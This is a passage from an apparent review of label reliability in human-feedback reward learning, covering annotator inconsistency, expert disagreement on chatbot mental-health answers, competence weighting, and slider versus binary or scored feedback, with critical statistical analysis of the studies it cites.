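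Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences, which people form when asked, using whatever considerations come to mind. For example, people choose differently when the same treatment is described as having a "90% survival rate" rather than "10% mortality". Other labels are measurement artefacts, which occur when someone misreads the task. The remaining labels reflect genuine preferences, some of them only partly formed.

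People without an opinion may choose an answer because of some irrelevant feature, such as the wording or which answer comes first. The reward model will then learn to reward that feature. This is a greater danger than people choosing at random, which would only add noise to the data.

The paper proposes four checks. Showing annotators the same item again later can reveal large changes in their answers, which suggest a non-attitude. Rewording the item tests whether their preference was constructed from the wording. Swapping the order of two answers exposes people who pick by position. Asking about different cases of one underlying value shows whether someone holds a coherent position on it.

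Ghafouri and colleagues used PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people rated chatbot answers from 1 to 100. They found 44 cases in which one person gave scores at least 15 points apart to the same answer, from the same model, to the same prompt. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They classified 25 of the 44 cases (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

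The 57% is a share of cases selected for their large differences, so it doesn't estimate how common non-attitudes are among all labels. The classification also depends on the researchers' own view of which content people could care about. They classified all 18 greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes because they couldn't think of a preference that would explain the scores. They matched on the prompt, the answer and the model, but not on the earlier conversation, and a stock reply may fit one conversation better than another.

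To study the effect of rewording, they used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. On three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of the 281 paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and 0. This is better evidence of instability than the PRISM cases because it includes the people who answered consistently, but it rests on only three pairs of requests.

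### What removing inconsistent annotators did

In the paper's most quoted result, removing inconsistent annotators flipped the majority harm classification for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by over 13 points out of 100, though both figures are less direct than they seem.

The more consistent half of the annotators rated requests as 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half. If the two halves supplied equal numbers of ratings, dropping the less consistent annotators would raise the overall mean by half that difference, or 6.6 points.

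The flips come from a simulation that drew five annotators at a time for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether the harm rating passed 50. Compared with drawing from everybody, drawing only from the more consistent half changed 17 classifications, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. The published 18.6% may combine both sets of changes, since 28 would be 18.6% of about 150 prompts, while 17 would be 18.6% of only about 91. Removing a random half of the annotators would also flip some prompts with ratings near 50, and the simulation doesn't include that baseline, so it doesn't show how many of the flips are due to inconsistency.

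The measure of inconsistency is also a problem because it doesn't use repeated questions. It is the variance of a person's ratings within one theme, such as self-harm, divided by the variance of randomly chosen ratings from the same person. Suppose one request asks how to recognise the warning signs of self-harm and another asks for methods. Someone who rates them 5 and 95 for harm adds a lot of variance within the theme, even though they might give exactly the same ratings a month later. Someone who rates both 90 adds none. People who judge the specific request will therefore tend to look less consistent than people who object to the whole topic, and will also tend to give lower harm ratings. That could produce the 13-point difference even if everyone's ratings were stable.

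### Noise or a difference in values

Critics of filtering can argue that disagreement often reflects real differences in what people value. If so, removing the people who disagree changes whose values the reward model learns. The same objection applies to methods that favour consensus. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues estimate how reliable each annotator is, infer a true label, and prioritise pairs on which people agree. This works well if the minority is mistaken, but it discards the minority's preference as an error if they want something different.

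Some evidence suggests that people differ from one another in lasting ways. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two texts on a five-point scale and later rated some pairs again in reverse order. Every repeat rating was within one point of the original, while different people's ratings were within one point of each other in 78% to 84% of comparisons, depending on the kind of similarity. Random ratings would be that close 52% of the time. People may be less consistent when judging preference than similarity. Ghafouri and colleagues found that politics, religion and demographic traits explained almost none of the variation in their inconsistency measure. This is evidence against explaining disagreement simply by opposing social groups, but individuals may still differ. *Who and What?* (2026) found that variation in labels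 came largely from individuals' reactions to particular items.

To tell wavering from lasting disagreement, *What Does Disagreement Mean?* compares two rates: how often two people disagree with each other, and how often one person disagrees with their own earlier answer. The difference between the rates measures the lasting part of the disagreement. If choices are coded as +1 and −1, it equals half the variance between people's average answers. Together with an option to abstain, these rates separate three explanations of an even split:

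| Why the choices split 50–50 | Two people disagree | One person disagrees with themselves | Abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees reasons for both and wavers | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two equal camps hold firm views | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The rate at which people change their own answers can be subtracted from the rate at which they disagree with one another only if both rates come from the same items. In the memory study, 32% of answers changed, but that figure can't be subtracted from a disagreement rate for summaries or robot clips.

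However, people with the same values can still disagree consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every retest, as will someone who takes it to mean "emotionally supportive", though both may want the same thing from a chatbot. Interviews or clearer instructions could reveal this. For robot clips, researchers could mark the moments that labellers tend to overlook, as Lyu and colleagues' interface does, and ask again. Pointing out a collision should resolve a disagreement if one person had missed it, but not if one cares more about speed and the other about safety.

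Basic retests are cheap. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget. They recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a different session. They also advise at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, more than the average of seven or eight for returning participants in the memory study.

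## Are experts' labels more reliable?

Expertise could improve labels because experts may notice differences that novices miss, and they may agree on which differences matter. A surgeon who compares clips of two suturing robots might notice that one pulls its stitches too tight. Two surgeons who notice this might still disagree about whether it matters more than the other robot's slowness.

In the Bradley–Terry model, a sharper eye means a larger scale factor β, while a shared standard means that people's reward gaps point the same way. Suppose two people compare the same pair of clips, and each of them values one clip more by a gap of 1. The chance that they choose the same clip is then:

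| | β = 0.5 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both value the same clip more | 53% | 91% |
| Each values a different clip more | 47% | 9% |

As two people get better at telling clips apart, they agree more often if they share a standard, but less often if their standards are opposed, because each person picks their own favourite more reliably. Experts who disagree may therefore be very good at telling the clips apart.

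### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate chatbot answers about mental health. They wrote prompts in which an imaginary user described problems such as suicidal thoughts, hallucinations or heavy drinking, at three levels of severity and three levels of directness, and collected 360 answers from four language models. Each psychiatrist rated every answer without knowing which model it came from. This produced 1,080 annotations of eight ratings each.

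The rubric described every point on eight five-point scales, where 1 was worst and 5 was best. Two scales covered safety (how severe any harm could be and how likely it was), and the other six covered the quality of the answer. On the severity scale, 1 meant that death or irreversible harm was likely and 5 meant no foreseeable harm. Before they started, the psychiatrists spent 90 minutes going over the scales, rating practice answers and discussing their differences.

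They still agreed poorly. The study's headline range for the intraclass correlation (ICC), 0.09 to 0.30, describes a single psychiatrist's rating. The average of all three ratings is more reliable, at 0.22 to 0.56:

| Factor | ICC, one rater | ICC, average of three | Mean rating: A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.09 | 0.22 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.16 | 0.37 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
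| Severity of harm | 0.19 | 0.41 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.20 | 0.43 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.20 | 0.44 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.26 | 0.51 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.27 | 0.53 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.30 | 0.56 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Jafari and colleagues cite trials of psychiatric diagnosis in which kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.78, depending on the disorder, so some disagreement among the psychiatrists was to be expected. The online workers in Broukhim and colleagues' study reached an ICC of 0.24 for a single rating of a written answer, about the same as the psychiatrists. But the two groups rated different answers on different scales, so this doesn't show that psychiatrists judge no better than the public.

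The ICC also depends on how much the rated answers differ. If real differences between answers have a variance of 1 and everything else adds 1, the ICC is 0.50. If the same people rate answers whose real differences have a variance of only 0.2, and everything else still adds 1, the ICC drops to 0.17. The psychiatrists' average scores for harm lay between 3.9 and 4.8 out of 5, so they probably saw few dangerous answers. That would lower the ICC for harm even if all three could easily spot a dangerous answer.

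This version of the ICC also counts differences in strictness as disagreement, but these matter less for a reward model that learns from comparisons. If one psychiatrist scores every answer one point lower than another does, both still prefer the same answer in each pair. Differences in strictness explain most of the disagreement about boundaries. If each psychiatrist had given every answer their own average score, the three ratings would have differed from their mean by 0.69 points on average. The actual figure, averaged over the four language models, was about 0.77.

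Expert C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 for boundaries, so about 85% of randomly drawn pairs would be tied at 2. Krippendorff's alpha for this factor was −0.20, which Jafari and colleagues take to mean that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low. But a constant difference in strictness is enough to make alpha negative, and C's ratings hardly depended on A's. C gave a 2 to 96% of the answers that A rated 4 and to 89% of the rest.

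The psychiatrists disagreed most about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, where their ratings differed from the group's mean by 0.60 points on average. The figure was 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), the least divisive topic. Jafari and colleagues emphasise suicide and self-harm, although disagreement was marginally higher for hallucinations. They find it striking that the psychiatrists agreed more about ADHD, where guidelines are less prescriptive. A difference as large as the one between suicide and ADHD would arise by chance about 2% of the time, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the test compares one of the highest of ten topics with the lowest, and each topic had only 36 answers.

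### What the interviews explain

After the ratings, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes. Expert A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone, and generally passed those that couldn't. Expert B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and counted a safe but cold answer as a failure if it made the person close the chat. Expert C looked for attention to the user's culture and circumstances. C gave high marks for boundaries only if the chatbot explicitly said it was an AI and not a professional, while A was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

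Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists hold incompatible clinical philosophies, which no amount of training or discussion would reconcile. This convincingly explains the gap on boundaries, but the rubric probably widened it. Under the rubric, an answer scores 2 if it has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment, and 4 if it states its role clearly and recommends professional care when needed. An answer that recommends a doctor, avoids diagnosis and never mentions being an AI fits half of each description. If the rubric had included a separate question for each element, A and C might have agreed about everything in the answer and differed only on whether it needed a disclaimer.

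The case for a consistent outlook behind all of C's ratings is weaker. C gave the highest harm scores, and a high score means little harm in Jafari and colleagues' rubric, so C judged the answers safest. Jafari and colleagues nevertheless write that C saw the most harm in the answers, as well as the least therapeutic value.

No psychiatrist rated the same answer twice, so we can't tell from the study how often they would have contradicted themselves. People can also describe their standards coherently afterward even if they applied them inconsistently. C's strictness about boundaries was clearly stable, since it held for hundreds of answers. On the other factors, the psychiatrists may have disagreed partly because their own ratings were inconsistent and partly because their standards differed.

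### Questions on which experts agree

Three specialists in communication agreed much better when they judged empathy. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, took 200 text conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another offered support. The conversations came from four datasets, 50 from each, and each dataset had its own three to nine questions. Across all 21 questions, each expert gave 1,050 ratings. The researchers used weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large differences on a scale more than small ones. The median between experts was 0.58, but it varied greatly from question to question:

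| Question about the supporter | Between experts (median pair) | Experts and crowd workers | Experts and language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offered practical advice? | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Tried to explore the person's experiences and feelings? | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Shifted the focus to themselves? | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| Encouraged the person to elaborate? | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Would make the person feel understood? | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
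| Showed understanding by paraphrasing? | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| Communicated an understanding of the person's experience? | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| Was easy to understand? | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.27 |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that experts agree most about behaviour they can point to in the text, such as a question or a piece of advice, and least when they have to infer what somebody understood or intended. But experts agreed fairly well on whether a reply would make someone feel understood, which also requires inference. They agreed poorly on whether a reply was easy to understand, perhaps because most were and so differed little in this respect.

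Crowd workers agreed with the experts much less, with a median kappa of 0.33 between their ratings and the experts'. They were more generous than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions, and they sometimes interpreted the same words very differently. When a supporter replied that "we all wish things were different", the experts considered it dismissive. Four crowd workers variously counted it as validating the person's emotions, encouraging them to elaborate, showing understanding and dismissing their emotions. Even after up to an hour of training with feedback, the crowd workers who rated whether replies explored the person's feelings had a kappa of 0.51 with the experts, compared with 0.76 between experts.

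Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro probably agrees with the experts somewhat less than a fourth expert would, even though its prompt included three examples with expert scores. Its median kappa with the experts was 0.60, and the experts' kappa with one another was 0.58, but these figures aren't directly comparable. Kumar and colleagues compared the model with the median of three experts' ratings, which is less noisy than the single ratings they used to compare experts with one another. If one expert's reliability is 0.58, the Spearman–Brown formula gives an average of three a reliability of 0.81. A fourth expert of the same quality should then correlate with that average at about 0.68, the square root of 0.58 × 0.81.

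Weighted kappa is similar enough to the single-rater ICC for the contrast with the psychiatrists to be meaningful, but the contrast doesn't show that communication specialists have a better-defined craft. For three of the datasets, Kumar and colleagues deliberately included conversations that crowd workers had scored high and low, which gave the experts larger differences to detect. All three experts also co-wrote the paper, and one had trained with another, so some of their agreement may come from a shared school of thought.

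In one of the datasets, the people with the problems also rated how the replies made them feel. On six questions, their ratings agreed with the crowd workers' at a median kappa of 0.33 and with the experts' at a median of 0.11. If the hidden reward is how a reply feels to the person who receives it, the experts' labels may consistently measure something else.

Another possible explanation, from Kumar and colleagues, is that recipients and crowd workers both inflate their ratings to be polite. Inflated ratings alone can't produce a positive kappa, so the crowd workers must have had some ability to tell which replies people liked. But the experts rated more strictly, which would lower their kappa with the recipients even if they ranked the replies well. A reward model trained on choices depends on the ranking, and we can't tell from these figures which group's ranking was closer to the recipients'.

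### Evidence, extension or authority

Whether to average experts' labels depends on what the labels are for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for labellers. They may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider, provide evidence about something the designers don't know, or have authority to decide how the system should behave because of whom they represent. Coyne writes about labellers in general, but the distinction helps to explain why it matters when psychiatrists disagree.

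If the labels are meant to extend the designers' judgement, the designers can overrule any expert. OpenAI's InstructGPT project, an early large-scale use of human feedback on language models, largely worked this way. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they preferred labellers who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. Designers who want every answer to include an explicit disclaimer should therefore use Expert C's ratings for boundaries and leave out A's. Averaging the two would move the labels away from what they want.

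Averaging makes most sense when labels are evidence of a fact, such as whether a dose is safe. If three experts are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If they all learned the same outdated rule, they will make the same mistakes and a vote won't correct them.

Labels can also be evidence of what a community thinks, such as whether users find a phrase offensive. Because opinions differ, Coyne recommends keeping the share of people on each side rather than a single verdict. Three psychiatrists are a poor sample of a chatbot's users, but they could still be useful if they predicted users' reactions well.

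Expertise alone doesn't give labellers authority. Coyne argues that labelling alone doesn't give an individual authority either. A group could acquire it by representing the public, if the company agreed to follow its decisions, making the group a kind of small legislature. Psychiatrists chosen for their training don't meet those conditions. If a group does, averaging its labels is a voting rule, so it has to be fair to the minority as well as statistically efficient.

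These roles also determine whether low agreement is a problem. Disagreement means that at least one labeler is wrong if the labels are supposed to match the designers' view or a fact. But when labels are supposed to represent a population, people are entitled to differ, and removing the dissenters makes the labels less representative.

Jafari and colleagues object to averaging experts' ratings because the result may match no expert's judgement. If A rates an answer's boundaries 4 and C rates them 2, the average is 3, which in the rubric describes a chatbot that gives a partial disclaimer but is still a little too directive. Neither psychiatrist reported that. The objection is weaker when the ratings are only used to rank answers, because a compromise between two standards can be a reasonable goal. But averaging doesn't give both standards equal influence here, because C gave almost every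 answer a 2, so A and B would determine nearly the whole ranking.

Jafari and colleagues recommend that experts declare their clinical outlook before they start, so that researchers can keep the ratings from each outlook separate. Coyne recommends dividing the task into questions and choosing suitable labellers for each. For example, experts could judge whether a dose is correct while designers decide the chatbot's tone. Someone must still decide how much accuracy and tone count towards the final reward, and Coyne notes that this again means choosing between designers, experts and the public.

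### Competence and preference

An expert may also reject the better option because they don't feel able to carry it out. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an AI system recommends that primary-care clinicians start patients with heart failure on an SGLT2 inhibitor, a type of drug that reduces hospital admissions by about a quarter. Of 50 clinicians, 35 doubt their own skill and so override the recommendation, for instance by referring the patient to a cardiologist. A model trained to treat each override as a preference will score the drug as a poor choice and stop recommending it.

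Agreement can be just as misleading. If a clinician accepts 95% of recommendations without much thought, each acceptance is weak evidence of that recommendation's quality.

Singh and colleagues propose to estimate each clinician's competence in each medical field, on a scale from 0 to 1, and to let the scale factor grow with it:

$$\beta = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \times \text{competence}$$

β also weights each choice in training. An experienced doctor's choice to reject the drug because the patient's potassium is too high therefore affects the fitted reward much more than the choice of a nurse practitioner who has never prescribed it.

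Whether this changes the recommendation depends on the constants β₀ and β₁. Suppose the 35 clinicians who refer have a competence of 0.2 and the 15 who prescribe have a competence of 1. With β₀ = 1 and β₁ = 2, the referrals total 49 and the prescriptions 45, so referral still wins. With β₁ = 4, the totals are 63 and 75, so prescribing the drug wins.

A low β is also a poor fit for the clinicians who refer, because it makes choices more random, and these clinicians refer consistently to avoid the risk of managing the treatment badly. The model would need a term for that risk to separate competence from preference. Without one, it can only give these choices less weight, without accounting for the reason behind them.

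The method estimates a clinician's competence from how well the current reward model predicts their choices, so skilled clinicians who disagree with the model can get low scores. If the first version of the reward matches the choices of the 35 clinicians who refer, the 15 skilled ones will look incompetent. Similarly, a psychiatrist with C's standards could get a low score from a model trained mainly on colleagues like A and B.

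Singh and colleagues recognise the circularity. They propose to test the finished model against patients' outcomes. If the treatments it prefers are associated with worse outcomes, they would start again with stronger assumptions about competence. That test needs careful causal analysis, because clinicians may refer sicker patients more often. They also warn that if skilled clinicians share a bias, giving them more weight will amplify it. They developed the framework at Altitude, a company that uses it in clinical work, and have not yet published results.

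Someone who labels robot clips doesn't have to perform the task, so fear of doing it badly should matter less. The ability to recognise a good decision still matters, especially if people judge by regret, as Knox and colleagues propose. Researchers could measure that ability by giving experts and novices the same pairs of clips, including some where one decision is known to be better. Repeating some pairs later would show whether the remaining disagreements last.

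## What does a continuous judgement add to a binary choice?

A continuous judgement, such as a slider position, records how strongly a person prefers one option, which a binary choice does not. This helps only if people can place the slider with some precision and use it consistently across pairs.

### How scale feedback works

In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021), people compare robot trajectories with a slider. In the main example, a robot bringing someone a drink has to move it past a pan on a stove. The slider runs from −1 (a strong preference for trajectory B) to 1 (a strong preference for trajectory A), and the middle means no preference.

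Their model of the person starts from the reward gap. Let $S$ be the saturation gap, the smallest gap at which the person pushes the slider all the way. Below it, the position is proportional to the gap:

$$\psi = \frac{G_A - G_B}{S} \quad \text{when } |G_A - G_B| < S$$

When the reward gap exceeds $S$ in either direction, the slider position stays at 1 or −1. The model sets $S$ to a fraction α of the largest reward gap between any two available trajectories. For a gap a quarter of that size, a person with α = 0.25 pushes the slider to the end, while a person with α = 1 moves it a quarter of the way. The method estimates α for each person along with the reward.

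The model then adds a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ to ψ and rounds the result to the nearest notch. Suppose the gap is 2 and $S$ is 7. Without error, the person would put the slider at 0.29. An error of 0.1 moves this to 0.39, which rounds to 0.4 if the notches are 0.1 apart. On its own, a recorded position of 0.4 would suggest a gap of 2.8.

Notches 1 apart leave only three positions on the slider: "prefer A", "about equal" and "prefer B". Wilde and colleagues call this a soft choice and use it as the main comparison for the continuous slider.

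### A half-plane or a line

In this method, the reward is a weighted sum of features with unknown weights. Suppose there are two features, speed and clearance from the pan, with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. If trajectory A is 3 units faster than B but passes 1 unit closer to the pan, A's reward minus B's is $3w_1 - w_2$.

If someone who makes no errors chooses A, we learn that $3w_1 - w_2 \ge 0$. On a graph with the two weights as axes, the weights that satisfy this form a half-plane bounded by a line through the origin. They include the weights of a person who cares only about speed and of one who cares almost three times as much about clearance as about speed.

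Now suppose the same person puts a slider at 0.5 and we know that $S$ is 4. The gap is then 2, so $3w_1 - w_2 = 2$, which leaves only the weights on one line. In a second pair, A is ahead by 2 units of speed and 1 unit of clearance, and the person puts the slider at 0.75, so $2w_1 + w_2 = 3$. The two lines cross where both weights are 1. If we knew only that the person chose A both times, the possible weights would form a wedge that still includes the weights of people who don't care about clearance at all.

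Nobody knows $S$ in practice. If it were 8 instead of 4, the same two slider positions would give weights of 2 and 2. Their ratio would stay the same, though, and it determines which trajectory is best. A slider pushed to its end is less informative, because it shows only that the gap is at least $S$. That still leaves a half-plane of possible weights, but a smaller one than a binary choice leaves.

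Wilde and colleagues prove that, when the same questions are answered without error, the worst estimate consistent with the slider answers is never worse than the worst estimate consistent with the choices. This is because any weights that fit the slider position also fit the choice. But error-free choices between enough varied pairs would also narrow the possible weights to a single ratio. When the same few weights apply to every pair, the slider therefore reduces the number of questions needed but reveals nothing that enough choices wouldn't.

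### Simulated drivers

Wilde and colleagues simulated people judging a car's driving to see how many questions the slider saves. The reward had ten features, including lane keeping, speed and distance from another car. They drew 71 sets of weights at random and combined each with four values of α, which made 284 simulated people. The slider error had a standard deviation of 0.1.

They measured alignment, the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true weights. It is 1 when the estimated weights have the right proportions and about 0 when they are unrelated to the true ones. The program chose pairs at random or by one of two strategies:

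| How the program chose pairs | Soft choice, 10 answers | Slider, 10 answers | Soft choice, 20 answers | Slider, 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most informative pairs | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Pairs that would be costliest to confuse | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Random pairs | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.77 |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives slightly different ones for 20 answers, such as 0.77 and 0.86 for the most informative pairs. In the appendix, ten slider answers did slightly better than 20 soft choices with every strategy. The difference in driving was smaller. The trajectory chosen using the estimated weights had 93% to 98% of the best available reward after 20 soft choices, and 99% or 100% after 20 slider answers.

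The simulation gave the slider a built-in advantage. Wilde and colleagues produced each soft choice by rounding a noisy slider position to −1, 0 or 1, so the choice could contain no information that a finer reading of the slider lacked. The rounding turned every position between −0.5 and 0.5 into "about equal", so a simulated person with a saturation gap of 7 would usually call a gap of 2 a tie. Strict choices, which lack the middle option, did slightly worse still. The simulation shows how much the slider gains if people are equally precise when they slide and when they choose, but only data from people can show whether they are.

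### Thirty-two people and a robot waiter

Wilde and colleagues then ran two online studies with videos of the drink-serving robot. The trajectories differed in the drink served, the orientation of the pan, whether the robot's path went behind or over the pan, and the height and speed of the movement. Participants first wrote down their preferences for each of these features, to encourage consistent answers. They answered ten questions of each kind and then saw the trajectory with the highest estimated reward.

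The first study had 18 participants and compared the slider with soft choices on random pairs. The second had 14 and compared them on pairs that the program selected to be informative. The main measure was how well the estimated reward predicted ten further slider answers from the same person. It is scored as the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to those answers, so closer to zero is better. The other scores are participants' ratings from 1 to 5.

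| Measure | Random pairs: soft choice | Random pairs: slider | Informative pairs: soft choice | Informative pairs: slider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction of ten slider answers | −51.2 | −36.2 | −46.0 | −28.8 |
| "The displayed trajectory fits my preferences" | 3.9 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Ease of answering | 4.5 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Expressiveness | 4.1 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 4.3 |

The slider predicted much better in both studies (p < 0.001), but people didn't clearly prefer the robot behaviour it produced. They rated the behaviour from soft choice higher in the first study and the behaviour from the slider higher in the second, and neither difference was statistically significant. People found soft choices easier and didn't find the slider more expressive. Wilde and colleagues suspect that the task was too simple, since ten questions of either kind were enough to find a trajectory that people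 liked. Predicting how someone compares two mediocre trajectories is harder than finding a good one.

The prediction scores may also overstate how much the program learned about preferences from the slider. If the scores use natural logarithms, a guess giving all 21 slider positions equal probability would score −30.4. Predictions from the rewards learned from soft choices scored far worse, which means they gave very low probability to the positions people chose. One likely reason is that three-way answers reveal little about how far a person tends to move a slider. The program could learn that habit from ten slider answers and use it to predict the next ten, even if it had learned nothing more about preferences for drinks and pans.

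To address a related objection, Wilde and colleagues re-ran the first study's analysis with a test set of three slider answers and three soft choices per person, and the slider still performed better. But half of that test set was slider answers, so a test on choices alone would be more convincing.

Direct replications of these robot studies are hard to find, and later experiments on robot trajectories have often kept the binary choice. In the user study of *CRED* (2026), for example, people picked the trajectory they preferred in a tabletop task and a navigation task. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) instead collects richer answers by letting people compare groups of behaviours at once. After 21 minutes of feedback with each method, the average reward was 1,043 for groupwise comparison and 648 for pairwise comparison. Groupwise comparison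 did better in seven of the ten sessions, but by chance alone it would do better in at least seven about one time in six.

### How precise the slider has to be

Fisher information measures how much we can expect to learn about an unknown number from an answer. Here the unknown number is the reward gap between two clips. One divided by the total information is roughly the smallest variance that an estimate of the gap can have. We can use Fisher information to compare a choice with a slider in the same unit.

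Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information in one choice is β² × p × (1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing A. With β = 1 this is at most 1/4, which it reaches at a tie. The information in a slider position is 1/(S²σ²), as long as the position isn't too close to the end and we ignore the rounding. With a saturation gap of 7, an error of 0.1 gives about 2.0 and an error of 0.4 gives about 0.13:

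| Reward gap | One choice | Slider, error 0.1 | Slider, error 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 2.0 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 2.0 | 0.12 |

When a pair is nearly tied, one rating on the precise slider gives about as much information as eight binary choices, while one on the imprecise slider gives half as much as a single choice. The two methods are equally informative when the slider's error is 0.29, so the slider is better for close pairs only if people place it more precisely than that.

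The slider compares better with a binary choice when the gap is wide, because nearly everyone then makes the same choice and the label is predictable. Even the imprecise slider gives more information than a choice once the gap exceeds about 1.7.

β and the saturation gap are invented, so these numbers only illustrate why Wilde and colleagues' estimate of human error matters. They simulated drivers with an error of 0.1, but for the human studies they used 0.35, which best predicted the answers of three pilot participants. With a saturation gap of 7, an error of 0.35 makes a slider answer worth two-thirds of a choice at a tie. With a gap of 4, the same error makes it worth two choices, because each notch covers a smaller range of rewards. Wilde and colleagues also take the high estimate as a sign that their model of the person may be wrong.

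An imprecise slider can identify the better clip less reliably than a binary choice. At a gap of 2, a slider with an error of 0.4 lands on the correct side of the middle 76% of the time, while a Bradley–Terry chooser with β = 1 picks the better clip 88% of the time. This can happen only if people make different errors when they choose than when they give a number.

### Comparing and scoring

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested the argument that scores must be at least as informative as comparisons because anyone can turn two scores into a comparison by checking which is higher. The argument works only if the scores imply the same comparisons that people would make directly.

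Shah and colleagues gave seven tasks to online workers, with 100 workers per task. Each worker was randomly assigned to score items one at a time or to compare them in pairs. In one task, for instance, workers estimated what share of a box a circle filled or said which of two circles filled more. The researchers then turned the scores into comparisons and counted how often each method got the order wrong. Their later paper, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), reports these results:

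| Task | Wrong order, comparing | Wrong order, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
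| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Taglines and search results have no correct order, so for those two tasks the percentages show how often workers disagreed with one another.

Comparing produced fewer errors on six of the seven tasks, though the advantage was large only for circles and piano notes. It was also faster on all seven, but the times are for whole tasks, and workers who compared may have had fewer answers to give because their questions came in pairs.

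The 2014 paper reported a much larger difference for city distances, with 46% of the order wrong when workers gave scores. The 2015 paper lowered this figure to 20%. It also reversed the result for taglines, where comparing had looked slightly better in the 2014 paper.

Even if choices contain fewer errors than scores, they may give a worse final estimate, because scores also carry information about how much items differ in quality. Shah and colleagues found that, when errors are normally distributed, the average squared error of the best estimate from either method is proportional to the number of items divided by the number of answers. The better method therefore depends on how noisy the scores are relative to the choices and how widely the items differ in quality, not on the number of answers.

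The theorem doesn't give the noise ratio at which comparing becomes better than scoring, and the bounds in the 2014 paper are too loose to settle any realistic case. Suppose that item qualities differ from the average by at most one standard deviation of the comparison noise. The bounds then guarantee that comparing is better if the variance of the scoring noise is more than about 10,000 times that of the comparison noise, and that scoring is better if it is less than about a fifty-thousandth.

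When two clips are nearly tied, a binary choice gives less information about the difference in their rewards than an equally noisy slider that measures that difference. If the noise in a choice is normal with standard deviation σ, one choice gives information of 0.64/σ². A slider whose error, in units of reward, also has standard deviation σ gives 1/σ². Recording only the direction therefore loses about a third of the information, and the slider gives more information than a choice if its error is less than about 1.25σ. Scoring each clip separately requires more accurate judgements, because the difference between two scores contains the errors of both.

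Shah and colleagues also estimated the true values from five randomly chosen workers at a time, for the three tasks where this was possible. Estimates from comparisons had about half the squared error of estimates from scores for city distances (0.168 against 0.330) and a somewhat lower error for piano notes (0.444 against 0.508). For spelling mistakes, the errors were nearly equal (0.358 against 0.350). Comparisons gave the better ranking in all three tasks.

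The result for distances needs checking. The ranking estimated from five workers' scores had a Kendall's tau of 0.085, so about 54% of pairs were in the right order. Yet single workers' scores supposedly put 80% of neighbouring questions in the right order. An accuracy of 54% matches the 46% error in the 2014 paper, and both papers give the same estimates, so these may rest on data that the authors later corrected.

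The 2014 paper's practical advice is still sound. It recommends collecting a few answers of each type where the truth is known and measuring the noise before choosing a method. Because the theoretical bounds are so wide, it also makes sense to compare the resulting estimates directly.

### The same people in both formats

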